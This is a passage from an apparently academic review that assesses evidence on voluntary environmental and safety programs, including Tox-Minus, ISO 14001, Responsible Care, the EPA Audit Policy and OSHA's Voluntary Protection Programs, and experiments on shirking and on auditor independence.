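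WasteWise asked its members to reduce their solid waste. Researchers couldn't measure the program's effect on waste because they had no figures for non-members. Delmas and Keller (2005) looked at which members sent the annual reports the program asked for. Failing to report is a mild form of shirking, but researchers can observe it directly. Companies were more likely to report if they had a committed chief executive or had joined to learn how to reduce waste. Those that joined late, or because membership was free, were less likely to.

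### Ohio's Tox-Minus initiative

Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted states in the Toxics Release Inventory, and in 2007 its environmental agency started a voluntary program to improve that ranking. The agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters and gave them a month to answer. Of the 53 plants that joined, 44 had received an invitation.

Each plant set its own five-year goal and could revise it later. The agency published the goals and promoted success stories. It also offered technical advice from staff who promised not to tell inspectors what they saw. Members had to report their progress every year. All 53 did so for 2008, but only 42 did for 2009.

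Griffiths and colleagues compared 48 of the members with other Ohio plants. They also matched each member with a non-member that had similar emissions, inspections and type of business before the program. The table gives average air emissions per plant.

| | 2003 (pounds) | 2012 (pounds) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 members | 1,006,000 | 312,000 | 69% |
| 48 matched non-members | 801,000 | 352,000 | 56% |
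| All 264 non-members | 272,000 | 100,000 | 63% |

Members' emissions fell most, but the invitation to join may have mattered more than membership. In the model that Griffiths and colleagues consider most defensible, invited plants that declined to join cut their emissions by about 708,000 pounds more than plants that were not invited and did not join. Invited plants that joined cut only about 182,000 pounds more than those that declined. A letter naming a plant as one of the state's hundred largest polluters could well worry its manager, whether or not the plant joins.

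However, the effect of the invitation appears only when emissions are measured in pounds. In percentage terms, neither invited plants nor members improved faster than the rest. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that invited plants took the letter as a warning to reduce their total emissions and ignored percentages.

A simpler explanation is that the agency invited the biggest emitters. If a plant emitting a million pounds and a plant emitting 100,000 pounds both halve their emissions, the larger one cuts 450,000 pounds more, even if the letter had no effect. Matching doesn't solve this, because it pairs members with non-members and leaves invited plants larger than uninvited ones. The comparison is also small, since only about 14 of the 48 matched non-members were not invited. The claim that the letters reduced pollution is therefore plausible but poorly supported.

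Griffiths and colleagues found one result in favour of joining. Members cut emissions covered by the federal Clean Air Act more than non-members did, both in pounds and proportionally, though the proportional result was significant only at the 10% level. In this model, the estimate describes plants that joined without an invitation, of which the sample had only seven.

If plants that decline to join still improve because of regulators' letters, the usual comparison between members and non-members will underestimate what a program achieves. The EPA sent thousands of such letters for its 33/50 program, so studies of that program could have the same problem.

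### Comparing states instead of firms

Bui and Kapon (2012), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, compared states with and without pollution-prevention programs, drawing on differences in when states adopted them. According to Griffiths and colleagues, the study found that the programs reduced the average plant's yearly toxic releases by 10 to 15% relative to plants in states without comparable programs.

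This is among the most encouraging results for voluntary programs. The method counts every plant in a state, including those that never joined, so it doesn't matter which firms chose to take part. It also picks up benefits that spread from members to their neighbours. But states also choose their policies, and a state that starts such a program may also be hiring inspectors or tightening permits, which would give its plants other reasons to release less.

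A program can also have effects that emissions data don't show. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that industries with higher participation in 33/50 later produced fewer patented innovations. One possible explanation is that companies under pressure to show quick results put off research with longer-term benefits.

### Plants with outside certification

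The programs described so far mostly relied on members' own reports. ISO 14001, the environmental-management standard, instead requires an outside audit, although the public doesn't see the results.

Early studies reported that certified companies cut waste and used fewer resources, but Vidovic and colleagues advise caution about these findings. One study covered only certified companies, so it had no comparison group. Two others relied on questionnaires, and the managers who judged how well certification had worked were probably the same ones who had decided to seek it.

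Later studies used better comparisons. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) followed certified and uncertified plants over time. Their methods differed, but both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more. Vidovic and colleagues regard these two studies as the most systematic. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions and that a plant's emissions fell the longer it held its certificate. But King and colleagues (2005) found that certification had, if anything, a slightly negative effect on improvement. In their view, a certificate is evidence to outsiders that a plant is working on its management system, not that it pollutes less.

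Russo's finding about time could mean that a management system helps a plant find and fix problems year after year. It could also mean that plants with poor results gave up their certificates, leaving the better ones in the group with long experience.

ISO 14001 has a better overall record than most self-monitored programs. The audits may be the reason, but some plants also need the certificate to keep a customer, such as a carmaker. Managers who might lose a contract have a stronger reason to take the standard seriously than those who might lose only recognition.

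### Trade associations that expel members

Trade associations in other industries offer a useful contrast with Responsible Care, because they wrote similar codes and enforced them very differently.

The textile makers' code required the least. It was optional for members of the association, and about a third signed up, many of them suppliers to clothing brands that had their own codes. Participants had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental problems, but nobody checked these descriptions at the time of Nash's study. The forestry and paper association made its code a condition of membership but left outside verification optional, and about 36 members had chosen to be verified.

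The chemical distributors were much stricter. In 1992 their association suspended several companies for missing the deadline for their first self-assessment. All of them then complied and rejoined. The association later expelled firms that refused outside review altogether. By April 2000, auditors had completed more than 120 on-site checks and found three companies whose management systems were so deficient that they needed a second audit. Such companies had a year to correct the problems and had to pay for the second audit.

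The threat of expulsion affected who belonged to the distributors' association, since a firm that wouldn't admit an auditor couldn't stay. It also got members to finish their paperwork. It is unclear whether members' warehouses became safer. Nash called for studies of the question but could cite none.

The distributors' customers and suppliers may have influenced them more than their association did. Nash describes a 1995 study in which Howard and colleagues interviewed people at 16 mid-sized Responsible Care companies. Some said the program had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. But all 16 companies now audited the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals and demanded much more of their distributors, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short.

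The association's own audits checked only that a written procedure existed. A group of 18 manufacturers went further and paid for inspections of how distributors worked in practice, such as how they unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on the firms they trade with. A manufacturer can stop doing business with a careless distributor. The idea is reasonable, but it still needs to be tested by comparing accidents or emissions at distributors that faced this pressure with those at distributors that didn't.

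### Do checks and penalties explain the results?

The table groups the programs by how they checked their members. The grouping of the smaller federal programs is based on Vidovic and Khanna's general observation that nearly all American government programs lack explicit rewards or penalties and most rely on members' own reports.

| Program | Result for members compared with others |
|---|---|
| **No compulsory outside audit, little or no penalty** | |
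| Responsible Care before 2005 | No faster fall in emissions; possibly fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | Disputed |
| Greenhouse-gas register | Emissions rose while others' fell |
| Climate Challenge | No better, possibly worse |
| Climate Wise | Better for one or two years |
| Sustainable Slopes | No difference |
| Strategic Goals | No early difference, later improvement |
| Tox-Minus | Larger cuts in pounds, not in proportional terms |
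| **Compulsory outside audit, weak or unclear penalty** | |
| ISO 14001 | Larger cuts in the two most systematic studies; no benefit in another |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | No detectable change in emissions or accidents |
| **Compulsory outside audit and actual expulsions** | |
| Chemical distributors' code | Unknown |

None of the self-monitored programs was a clear and lasting success. ISO 14001 did better, which fits the view that members shirk less when an outsider checks their work. But almost all the evidence for audits comes from that one program. Responsible Care's switch to compulsory certification, the most direct test of audits, produced no detectable improvement.

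The evidence on penalties is even weaker. No study has measured performance in the one association in the table that repeatedly expelled members, so only theory supports the claim that expulsion makes plants cleaner or safer. The programs also differ in the outside pressures on their members, as well as in their rules. Metal finishers feared regulation, certified plants had customers to satisfy, and ski resorts may have faced little of either. With so few programs, it is impossible to separate the effect of audits and penalties from the effect of these pressures.

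## Whether membership brings lighter scrutiny: stock prices and enforcement records

A firm can gain from a voluntary program without making its plants any safer, provided that membership makes outsiders less strict. This claim comes in three versions:

- Inspectors visit members less often than non-members.
- Regulators and investors punish members less after an accident or a violation.
- Legislators leave the whole industry alone, including firms that never joined.

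Inspection records can show whether members get fewer visits, and records of fines can show whether they pay less for the same offence. Showing that a program prevented a law is much harder, because nobody can observe what law the industry would have faced without it. Share prices offer some indirect evidence, since investors bet money on how customers, insurers and legislators will react to an accident.

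Members may also deserve lighter treatment if their plants really are safer, although in the earlier numerical example fewer visits led a member to stop complying. Evidence that regulators go easier on members therefore needs to be combined with evidence on whether those members were performing better or worse than the plants that inspectors visited instead.

### What accidents cost other chemical companies

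An accident or scandal at one company can lower its competitors' share prices. Barnett and King cite research finding that one company's drug recall reduced the value of 50 rival companies' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After Bhopal, insurers grew reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

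To find out whether Responsible Care reduced this kind of damage, Barnett and King studied 735 listed firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for reports of fires, explosions and leaks, and found 359 possible accidents. Many were irrelevant, such as chlorine burns in swimming pools, and others lacked basic details. From the 123 that remained, they excluded Bhopal, 15 accidents that hurt nobody and 15 that coincided with other company news, which left 92.

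Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to accidents, so the study first estimated how each firm's shares normally moved with the stock market, using the 254 days before the accident. A share's abnormal return is the part of its movement that the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* and *b* describe how the firm's shares usually move with the market. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, so the shares normally rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If the market rises by 1% and the shares don't move, the abnormal return is −1.2%. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns over the five days after each accident.

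The companies responsible for the accidents lost about 1% of their value on average, and another 2.6% if an employee died. The table gives the estimated loss after an average accident for other firms in the same narrow line of business.

| Period | Loss in share value |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980-1984) | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985-1989) | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990-2000) | almost nothing |

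For a company worth $2 billion, a loss of 1.1% is $22 million, and it could suffer that loss several times a year through no fault of its own.

The improvement after 1989 was mainly in losses following accidents at members of the trade association. Before Responsible Care, other firms' stock prices fell about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at a member than after one at a non-member. Once the program began, the loss from members' accidents shrank by about 1.1 points relative to the loss from non-members' accidents, which more than removed the difference. Losses after non-members' accidents shrank by only about 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

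When another company had an accident, members' share prices fell at least as much as non-members'. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 1.2 percentage points worse for members to 0.1 better. Barnett and King compare members to neighbours who maintain a wall that contains their own trouble but doesn't keep out other people's. Firms that never joined benefited from the program as much as the companies that ran it.

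Lenox reached a compatible conclusion in a 2006 study, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*. According to Barnett and King's summary, the industry benefited from the program even though members cut their pollution no faster than other firms. This result fits the idea of a reputation commons better than that of a club, but it makes membership harder to explain, because a firm could have benefited without joining. Barnett and King leave open why firms joined, though one suggestion they mention is that large chemical companies, which buy from one another and from smaller suppliers, used their buying power to pressure others to conform.

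### Did Responsible Care cause the change?

The study has 30,751 observations, one for each firm after each accident, but they come from only 92 accidents. Chemical companies' share prices often move together, so 300 of them in the same week provide far less evidence than 300 separate accidents would. Standard errors that don't account for this make a result look more certain than it is.

Some of the comparisons depend on only a few accidents. If each accident contributed a similar number of firms, the published averages imply that only about four of the 92 accidents happened before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure is a weak baseline. The averages also imply that only about four accidents before 1990 occurred at companies outside the association. The finding that members' accidents once did more damage than other companies' accidents, but later did not, relies on those few cases.

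The estimates for firms in other lines of business are also odd. The model behind the table applies the improvement after 1989 to every firm with chemical operations, including those that had nothing in common with the plant where the accident happened. The coefficients imply that, in the 1990s, shares in these unrelated firms gained about 0.85% in the week after an average accident that killed nobody. There is no obvious reason for a fire at a fertiliser plant to make a cosmetics company more valuable. The shares of the firms in the sample may have done better in the 1990s than the market model predicted. If so, part of the apparent protection has nothing to do with accidents.

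Barnett and King partly deal with this in one version of their analysis, which adjusts for the year of each accident to remove anything that raised or lowered all the returns in that year. Accidents at members still did less damage after 1989, relative to accidents at non-members, than they had before. This is the best evidence that the program itself mattered, although the adjustment can't make up for the small number of early accidents.

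The public might also have been forgetting Bhopal, so Barnett and King added the number of days since the disaster to their model. They found no significant effect. The test is useful but not decisive, because with so few accidents to compare, a gradual loss of interest over the late 1980s is hard to distinguish from a sudden change in 1990.

New laws are another possible cause. In the early 1990s, federal rules on hazardous air pollutants became stricter and OSHA introduced its standard for preventing chemical accidents. An accident in 1987 might have convinced investors that expensive regulation was coming, but by 1993 much of it had arrived and share prices already reflected the cost. On this account, accidents hurt share prices less because regulators had acted, not because regulation had been pre-empted. This explains the general decline well, but it doesn't obviously explain why the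 decline was concentrated in accidents at members, unless the new rules mattered most to the large firms in hazardous sectors that tended to belong.

Even if Responsible Care did protect the industry, share prices can't show whether the industry deserved the protection. Barnett and King think the program worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and helped one another respond to emergencies, while the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his fears because he had seen the safety precautions and the monitoring of air and water. If what he saw was typical, he would have been right to be less alarmed by an accident there.

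A good guide could make a tour of a badly run plant just as reassuring as a tour of a well-run one. Barnett and King accept that outreach might improve relations with the public regardless of a firm's performance, and they did not measure how much members communicated. Members had not earned greater trust by their record on emissions, though they may have earned it on accidents if membership really did reduce them.

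### Inspections of 33/50 members

Share prices reflect what investors expected, so enforcement records are needed to establish what inspectors did. Some of the evidence comes from the EPA's 33/50 program, which officially rewarded its members only with certificates and publicity. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that regulators also relaxed their scrutiny of members, and that the prospect of this encouraged companies to join. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states with larger environmentalist constituencies.

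Because members' pollution also fell in this study, Innes and Sam describe an exchange in which companies had less trouble from regulators, and regulators got cleaner air and water without having to force anyone. If that is right, members earned the lighter treatment by polluting less.

This conclusion calls for caution. Other researchers found no reduction in members' emissions, so it is disputed whether regulators got lower emissions in return for lighter scrutiny. Inspectors might also have been responding to lower emissions rather than membership. A 2005 study by Decker found that regulators inspected plants less after the plants reduced their toxic pollution, which a plant could do without joining a program.

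Lower emissions of 17 chemicals also don't show that a company obeyed the law. Much of what companies released was legal, and inspectors look for violations. A company could replace a listed solvent, get credit for it in the EPA's reports and neglect a leaking waste tank that an inspector would have noticed. To find out whether relaxed scrutiny hid such problems, researchers would need a measure of compliance that doesn't depend on inspections. The emissions figures don't measure compliance, and they come from the companies themselves, which have less reason to be accurate when they expect fewer checks.

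A company that joins to avoid inspectors might have more to hide than one that joins for the publicity. Innes and Sam's results support the view that relief from scrutiny attracted members, but this isn't enough to establish adverse selection, because well-run companies also save time and money when inspectors stay away.

### Plants that report their own violations

The EPA's Audit Policy, launched in 1995, invites companies to search their own operations for violations of environmental law and report them, without joining a program. A company generally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. In return, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to label hazardous materials properly, and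 others had never installed required pollution-control equipment.

Reporting a violation should reveal more about a company than joining most voluntary programs does, because it requires more of the company, which has to run an internal auditing system and then draw a regulator's attention to its own offence. A company hiding something worse may decide that the risk is too great.

The EPA never promised fewer inspections to companies that reported their own violations, and its staff disagreed about whether self-reporting was a good sign. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), one inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that turned itself in. Another said he would be more suspicious, since a plant that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

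Toffel and Short studied plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act. They matched 688 plants that had reported violations with about 19,300 that hadn't. Matched plants were in the same industry and had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They then compared how the two groups changed over the following five years.

The researchers looked at inspections and at one-time releases, the Toxics Release Inventory's term for releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. After reporting a violation, plants had 17% fewer inspections and 20% fewer one-time releases than they would otherwise have had. Plants in the sample had averaged 1.7 one-time releases a year, and the estimated reduction was about 0.35 a year.

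The results differed greatly between plants with clean records and plants with poor ones. A plant had a clean record if regulators had cited no violation and taken no enforcement action against it in the year of the report or the two years before. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one-time releases | −23% (−33% to −12%) | −7% (−20% to +8%) |
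| Change in inspections | −23% | No detectable change |

Inspectors therefore seem to have eased their scrutiny of the plants that were improving and kept watching those that weren't. Toffel and Short conclude that regulators were good at telling the two apart. This may not have taken much skill, though, since the study sorted plants by violations already in the regulators' own files. An inspector who ignored the self-reports and went by the old record would still have watched the right plants, but wouldn't have reduced visits to the self-reporting plants with clean records.

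The figures for plants with poor records don't prove that self-policing failed there. The interval includes a reduction of up to 20%, and the difference between the two groups of plants was significant only at the 10% level.

Matching also can't rule out a recent change inside the company, such as a new environmental manager who reports an old violation and would have replaced the worn valves under any policy. The measure of one-time releases includes those from cleaning up old contamination, so a plant that finishes a cleanup will show a decrease even if it hasn't gotten better at preventing spills.

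These problems matter less for the question of lighter scrutiny than for the question of what caused the improvement. Plants that inspectors visited less often were having fewer accidental releases, whether because of the policy or a new manager, so lighter inspection seems justified in this case.

Lighter scrutiny may be harder to justify when a program is easier to join. Toffel and Short argue that regulators weaken a program's value as a signal when they try to make joining painless. They give the example of WasteWise, which the EPA advertised as free and flexible. A company could take part by filling in a short online form and doing nothing else, so a plant's membership would have given an inspector very little reason to relax.

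### Programs that promise fewer inspections

OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which began in 1982, explicitly exempt workplaces from routine inspections in exchange for maintaining a comprehensive safety program and low injury rates. Inspectors can still come after a death, a serious accident or a worker's complaint. OSHA reviews a site before admitting it, so a dangerous workplace can't obtain the exemption just by signing up.

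OSHA admits only workplaces that already have low recorded injury rates, so participants' low rates don't show that the program made them safer. The rates also come from employers' own injury records, and a manager who would lose the exemption by recording too many injuries has a reason to record fewer.

Federal auditors have been unable to determine whether the program works. Toffel and Short note that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that OSHA lacked the data to assess its voluntary programs fully. By then the exemption had existed for more than twenty years. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the same office found that OSHA's controls weren't good enough to ensure that only qualified sites stayed in, and that some sites had remained after workers died there.

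A death doesn't prove that a workplace is worse than others, especially if it employs thousands of people. It is more serious that OSHA couldn't reliably tell which members still met its standard. A site might deserve the exemption when it joins and then deteriorate, for instance after a change of owner. If nobody checks, it stays exempt based on an old review.

The EPA ran a similar program, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. It too admitted only facilities with good records, asked them to commit to more than the law required, and gave them a lower priority for routine inspections. According to Toffel and Short, it also gave members marketing help regardless of their results. A letter from members of Congress listed what the program offered, including motivational posters, flags, vehicle signs, and draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign.

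The EPA's inspector general examined a sample of 30 members in 2007 and found that only two had met all their commitments. The other 28 kept their membership and lower inspection priority without having done everything they promised in exchange. Some of them may have come close, and missing a voluntary target isn't illegal. The finding also doesn't show that members were more dangerous than the plants inspectors visited instead.

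Mexico's Clean Industry program is open to plants with poor records. A plant pays a private auditor to identify its environmental problems and agrees to correct them by a deadline. Regulators do not penalise it for those problems in the meantime, and it receives a certificate once it has corrected them. Blackman and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary Environmental Regulation in Developing Countries*, found that the threat of penalties drove plants to join. The program therefore attracted relatively dirty plants, which is what a regulator should want if joining makes them clean up.

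After certification, regulators did not fine plants in the program at a substantially lower rate than plants outside it, which suggests that any improvement was small or temporary. Fines are an imperfect measure of compliance because they depend on how often inspectors visit as well as on how often plants break the law. Certified plants may have complied less well than the comparison implies if inspectors visited them less often than other plants, and better if inspectors visited them more often.

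An agency may also reduce inspections without intending to reward anyone. Stafford's *Do 'Carrots' Work?* studied government programs that advise companies on how to comply with the law. State programs appeared to make inspections less likely for the smallest producers of hazardous waste, possibly because the same few employees give the advice and carry out the inspections. Plants could then get less scrutiny where a program exists, even if inspectors don't think better of them.

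### Penalties after a violation

Some programs openly offer participants reduced liability or lighter enforcement under a rule called a safe harbor. The Audit Policy does this for companies that report their own violations. Innes's *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* describes similar inducements in US states, some of which promise only modest reductions in sanctions. The Justice Department, the Defense Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have also offered leniency to companies that disclose fraud or other illegal conduct.

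The EPA's Audit Policy doesn't cover repeats of recent violations, violations that the agency would probably have found anyway, or violations that caused serious actual harm, so a company couldn't use it to avoid the consequences of a major accident. Leniency under these rules goes to companies that have given the regulator something useful, such as information about a problem and a commitment to fix it.

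The EPA agreed to shield livestock feedlots from enforcement action if they took part in a study of their air emissions. The data might lead to better rules later, but in the meantime the feedlots received protection whether or not they polluted less.

This evidence doesn't establish that regulators go easier on members of a trade-association code such as Responsible Care. To test that, researchers would have to compare the penalties that members and non-members paid for violations of similar seriousness. Comparing average fines wouldn't be enough, because members might pay less if their violations were minor, or more if they own larger plants. The stock-market study doesn't answer the question either, since its main results concern the losses of other companies rather than those of the member that had the accident.

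Whether members receive lighter scrutiny matters because penalties may affect behaviour more than inspections do. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines significantly reduced violations of water pollution limits, both at the firm that paid and at other firms under the same regulator. Milder enforcement actions had much less effect, and additional inspections improved compliance only weakly.

If that holds more widely, an agency can probably safely inspect members somewhat less often, provided that it still fines them for the violations it finds. Waiving fines for members would be riskier, because other firms would notice. But fines depend on inspections, since an agency can't fine a violation it never discovers. And even if one inspection more or fewer has little effect, a plant might not behave well if inspectors stopped coming altogether.

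### Did the program keep new laws away?

The chemical industry hoped that Responsible Care would help it avoid regulation. The political scientist Michael Givel examined internal trade-association documents in *Motivation of Chemical Industry Social Responsibility through Responsible Care* (2007) and concluded that the program's main purpose was to change public opinion about the industry while it opposed stronger health and environmental laws. That fits the Canadian association's hope of avoiding stricter rules on contaminants.

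Documents of this kind are good evidence of what their writers wanted, but weaker evidence of what an industry of around 180 companies wanted. A public-relations manager will describe a program as public relations, while an engineer at the same company may be rewriting its emergency plan. An association asking its members to spend money on safety also has good reason to stress the political benefits, because those will persuade a reluctant chief executive.

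The industry also didn't keep new laws away, even if it wanted to. Federal regulation of chemical plants grew considerably during the program's first years, and by 2002 the law required most of what the program's code did.

The laws might have been even stricter without the program. The near disappearance of share-price losses after accidents is consistent with this, because investors may have stopped expecting each accident to bring new rules. But share prices also reflect investors' concerns about lawsuits, insurance premiums and lost customers. The strongest test would compare legislatures under similar public pressure in places with and without a credible industry program. Responsible Care doesn't allow this comparison because it covered the whole United States at once. Survey experiments can still test whether voluntary action reduces people's support for a law.

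### Does lighter scrutiny reduce effort?

Lighter inspection has the most direct support of the three claims. Enforcement records show it for 33/50 members and for plants that reported their own violations, and OSHA grants it by rule. Several government programs provide for lighter punishment in their terms, but the evidence doesn't cover members of an industry's own code. The evidence that a program spares the whole industry from regulation consists of documents about motives and share prices that could have other explanations.

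For moral hazard in the narrow sense, lighter scrutiny would also have to make members try less hard. Toffel and Short come closest to testing this, because they measured both inspections and accidental releases. On average both fell, whereas moral hazard predicts that releases would rise as inspections fell. But the study estimates what happened after a plant reported a violation. The plant had then committed itself to regular internal audits, which should have reduced accidents, and inspectors visited less often, which might have increased them. Releases fell overall, but they might have fallen further if inspectors had kept visiting as often.

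To separate these effects, an agency could randomly choose which of its program's members get fewer inspections, then measure accidents or emissions in both groups, preferably with equipment the plants don't control. None of the studies described here did this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised pollution, but they did not show that lighter inspection was the reason. The evidence that regulators eased their scrutiny comes from other programs, where performance appears to have improved or is disputed. No one has yet tracked the same members to see whether fewer inspections led them to make less effort.

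## Experiments on shirking, auditing and support for regulation

Experiments can avoid selection bias because researchers randomly assign participants to different rules. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the rules. Most experiments on voluntary programs, however, use students instead of chemical companies, and the students play for small sums.

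### Breaking a promise in the laboratory

*The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, describes an experiment in which students could join an agreement and then break it. They played in groups of ten for experimental dollars, worth 10 US cents each. Every player started a round with 8 experimental dollars and could produce one unit of an unnamed product. Each unit cost its producer 7 and paid 3 to each of the ten players, including the producer, so the producer lost 4 while the group gained 23. Producing a unit resembles paying for a safety improvement at one company that helps the whole industry's reputation.

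Players first chose whether to join an agreement to produce, which took effect only if enough of them joined. In the simplest version, three members were enough, and the computer made them produce. Three is the smallest group that gains from cooperating. Each member of a group of three earns 10 (8 + 9 − 7), while each member of a group of two would earn 7, less than for doing nothing. As in Dawson and Segerson's model, a small group cooperates and everyone else free-rides.

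In another version, members could join and then not produce. An auditor checked each member with probability 0.8 and fined anyone caught cheating 6. Cheating saved 4 but led to an average fine of 4.8, so a player who cared only about average earnings would have produced. Members also paid for the audits through a cost of 8.08 each that McEvoy and colleagues built into the payoffs, which raised the smallest worthwhile group from three to six.

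Two more versions helped explain the results. One had the same costs and threshold of six but made promises binding. The other let members cheat but required all ten players to join. Each version ran for 52 group rounds.

| Version | Agreement took effect | Members who kept their promise | Average units produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three needed, promises binding | 96.2% | all | 4.10 |
| Six needed, promises binding | 61.5% | all | 3.81 |
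| Six needed, cheating possible | 53.8% | 68.4% | 2.46 |
| All ten needed, cheating possible | 88.5% | 71.3% | 6.31 |

When an agreement needed six members and audits were in place, the students should in theory have produced six units a round, but they produced 2.46. McEvoy and colleagues attribute 2.19 units of the shortfall to the higher cost and threshold, which kept many agreements from taking effect, and the other 1.35 to the opportunity to cheat.

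Nearly a third of the members cheated, although complying paid better on average by only 0.8 experimental dollars, or 8 cents. The students knew the audit probability and the fine, but they had to work out the expected penalty themselves. Those who didn't calculate it, or who liked taking risks, had little reason to comply. McEvoy and colleagues conclude that enforcement may have to be stricter than theory suggests.

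The experiment doesn't show how much the audits helped, because every version that let members cheat also had audits. Auditing also cost members more than the unit they had promised to produce, whereas an audit of a chemical plant presumably costs much less than the plant's equipment.

Requiring all ten players to join hardly changed how many kept their word, but it removed the option of free-riding by staying out, and agreements took effect much more often. A trade association would find this hard to copy, since Responsible Care might never have started if it had waited for every chemical firm to join.

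As in the early years of Responsible Care, the other members never learned who had failed to comply. In other ways the game was less like real business. Players couldn't talk, and the computer reshuffled the groups every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Cheating saved 40 cents in a session that paid about $23. A company deciding whether to skip an expensive repair has staff to work out the odds, and it may worry about lawsuits and customers. For these reasons, I would not read 68% as an estimate of how many firms keep their promises.

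In a later experiment, McEvoy (2012) replaced the auditor with the players, who could pay to punish one another. Members of the agreement and free-riders outside it were equally likely to punish a member who had cheated. Firms outside an agreement may therefore put pressure on members who shirk, although competing companies have few lawful ways to do so.

### Meeting a target under the threat of a tax

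A threat against the whole group might make members act even without a penalty for individual members. Suter, Vossler and colleagues tested this with groups of six students in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2006), a conference paper that preceded a 2010 article. Each student ran an imaginary firm with earnings modelled on those of a New York dairy farm. As with real farm runoff, the regulator could measure the total pollution but not each firm's share.

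Each of the six firms emitted 20 units if it made no effort, for a total of 120. The group's target was 72, or 12 per firm, and cutting 8 units cost a firm about 10 cents. If the group missed the target, all six firms paid a tax for the next three rounds and then got another chance to meet it. The tax on each firm was 2,500 tokens (about 3.6 cents) for every unit of the group's pollution above a threshold.

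Suter and colleagues set the threshold at 66 for a mild tax and 50 for a severe one. Under the mild tax, a group that cut its pollution to 72 once the tax began still owed tax on 6 units, and each firm lost about 64 cents over the three rounds. Under the severe tax, each firm in such a group lost about $2.36. Either loss is far more than the 10 cents a firm saved by making no effort. But a firm that expected another to miss its share had little reason to cut, because the tax would apply anyway.

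Another version weakened that excuse by lowering the threshold by one unit for each unit the group had overshot the target. A firm could then reduce the tax it paid later by cutting its pollution, even if the others did nothing. In the last version, which used the severe tax, players could talk for up to five minutes before four of the rounds, but could not make threats or offer one another money.

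The table shows the number of rounds, out of 18, in which each group met the target voluntarily. A group that missed the target spent the next three rounds under the tax, so a score of 14 means the group missed it once.

| Version | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild tax, no talking | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe tax, no talking | 0 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Tax rising with the overshoot, no talking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
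| Severe tax, talking allowed | 18 | 14 | 18 | 18 |

Eight of the twelve groups that couldn't talk never met the target. Yet 58 of the 72 players in the twelve groups did their share in the first round under the threat, emitting 12 units or less. If each of six players independently does so with probability 0.8, all six will do so only about 26% of the time. An industry can therefore miss its target even when most of its members comply, unless some firms make up for others.

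Effort also declined over time. Average emissions in the voluntary rounds rose from 14.8 units per firm in the first half of the game to 17.3 in the second under the mild threat, and from 12.9 to 14.2 under the severe threat. Both second-half averages were still below the roughly 20 units that players emitted in the opening rounds, when they faced no threat.

Almost all the difference in results came from whether groups could talk. The groups that could talk missed the target only once in total, when a player typed the wrong number and apologised at the next discussion. With only four groups per version, chance could explain the differences among the groups that couldn't talk, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between them and the groups that could. Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010), in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, likewise conclude that communication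 and the severity of the tax are critical.

The result is encouraging for trade associations, which hold meetings for this purpose. But the players knew the target, each firm's fair share and the exact tax they would pay if they failed. They also had identical costs, which made a fair division easy to find. Responsible Care had no common target and no definite tax behind it, and a legislature may take years to act or never act.

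### Changing who pays the auditor

Responsible Care's switch to outside certification had no clear effect on accidents or emissions, and one suspected reason is that members choose and pay their auditors. Plants in Gujarat, India, also chose and paid their environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed that arrangement for randomly chosen plants and followed the results for two years.

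The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programs. Of these, 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies revisited randomly chosen plants to check the auditors' readings.
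- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the permitted level when the true figure was typically higher. The new rules made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as meeting the standards. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution.

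Because the experiment made all four changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed. A trade association could collect audit fees with its members' dues and assign auditors at random. Without the repeat visits, though, an auditor could still skip a reading undetected.

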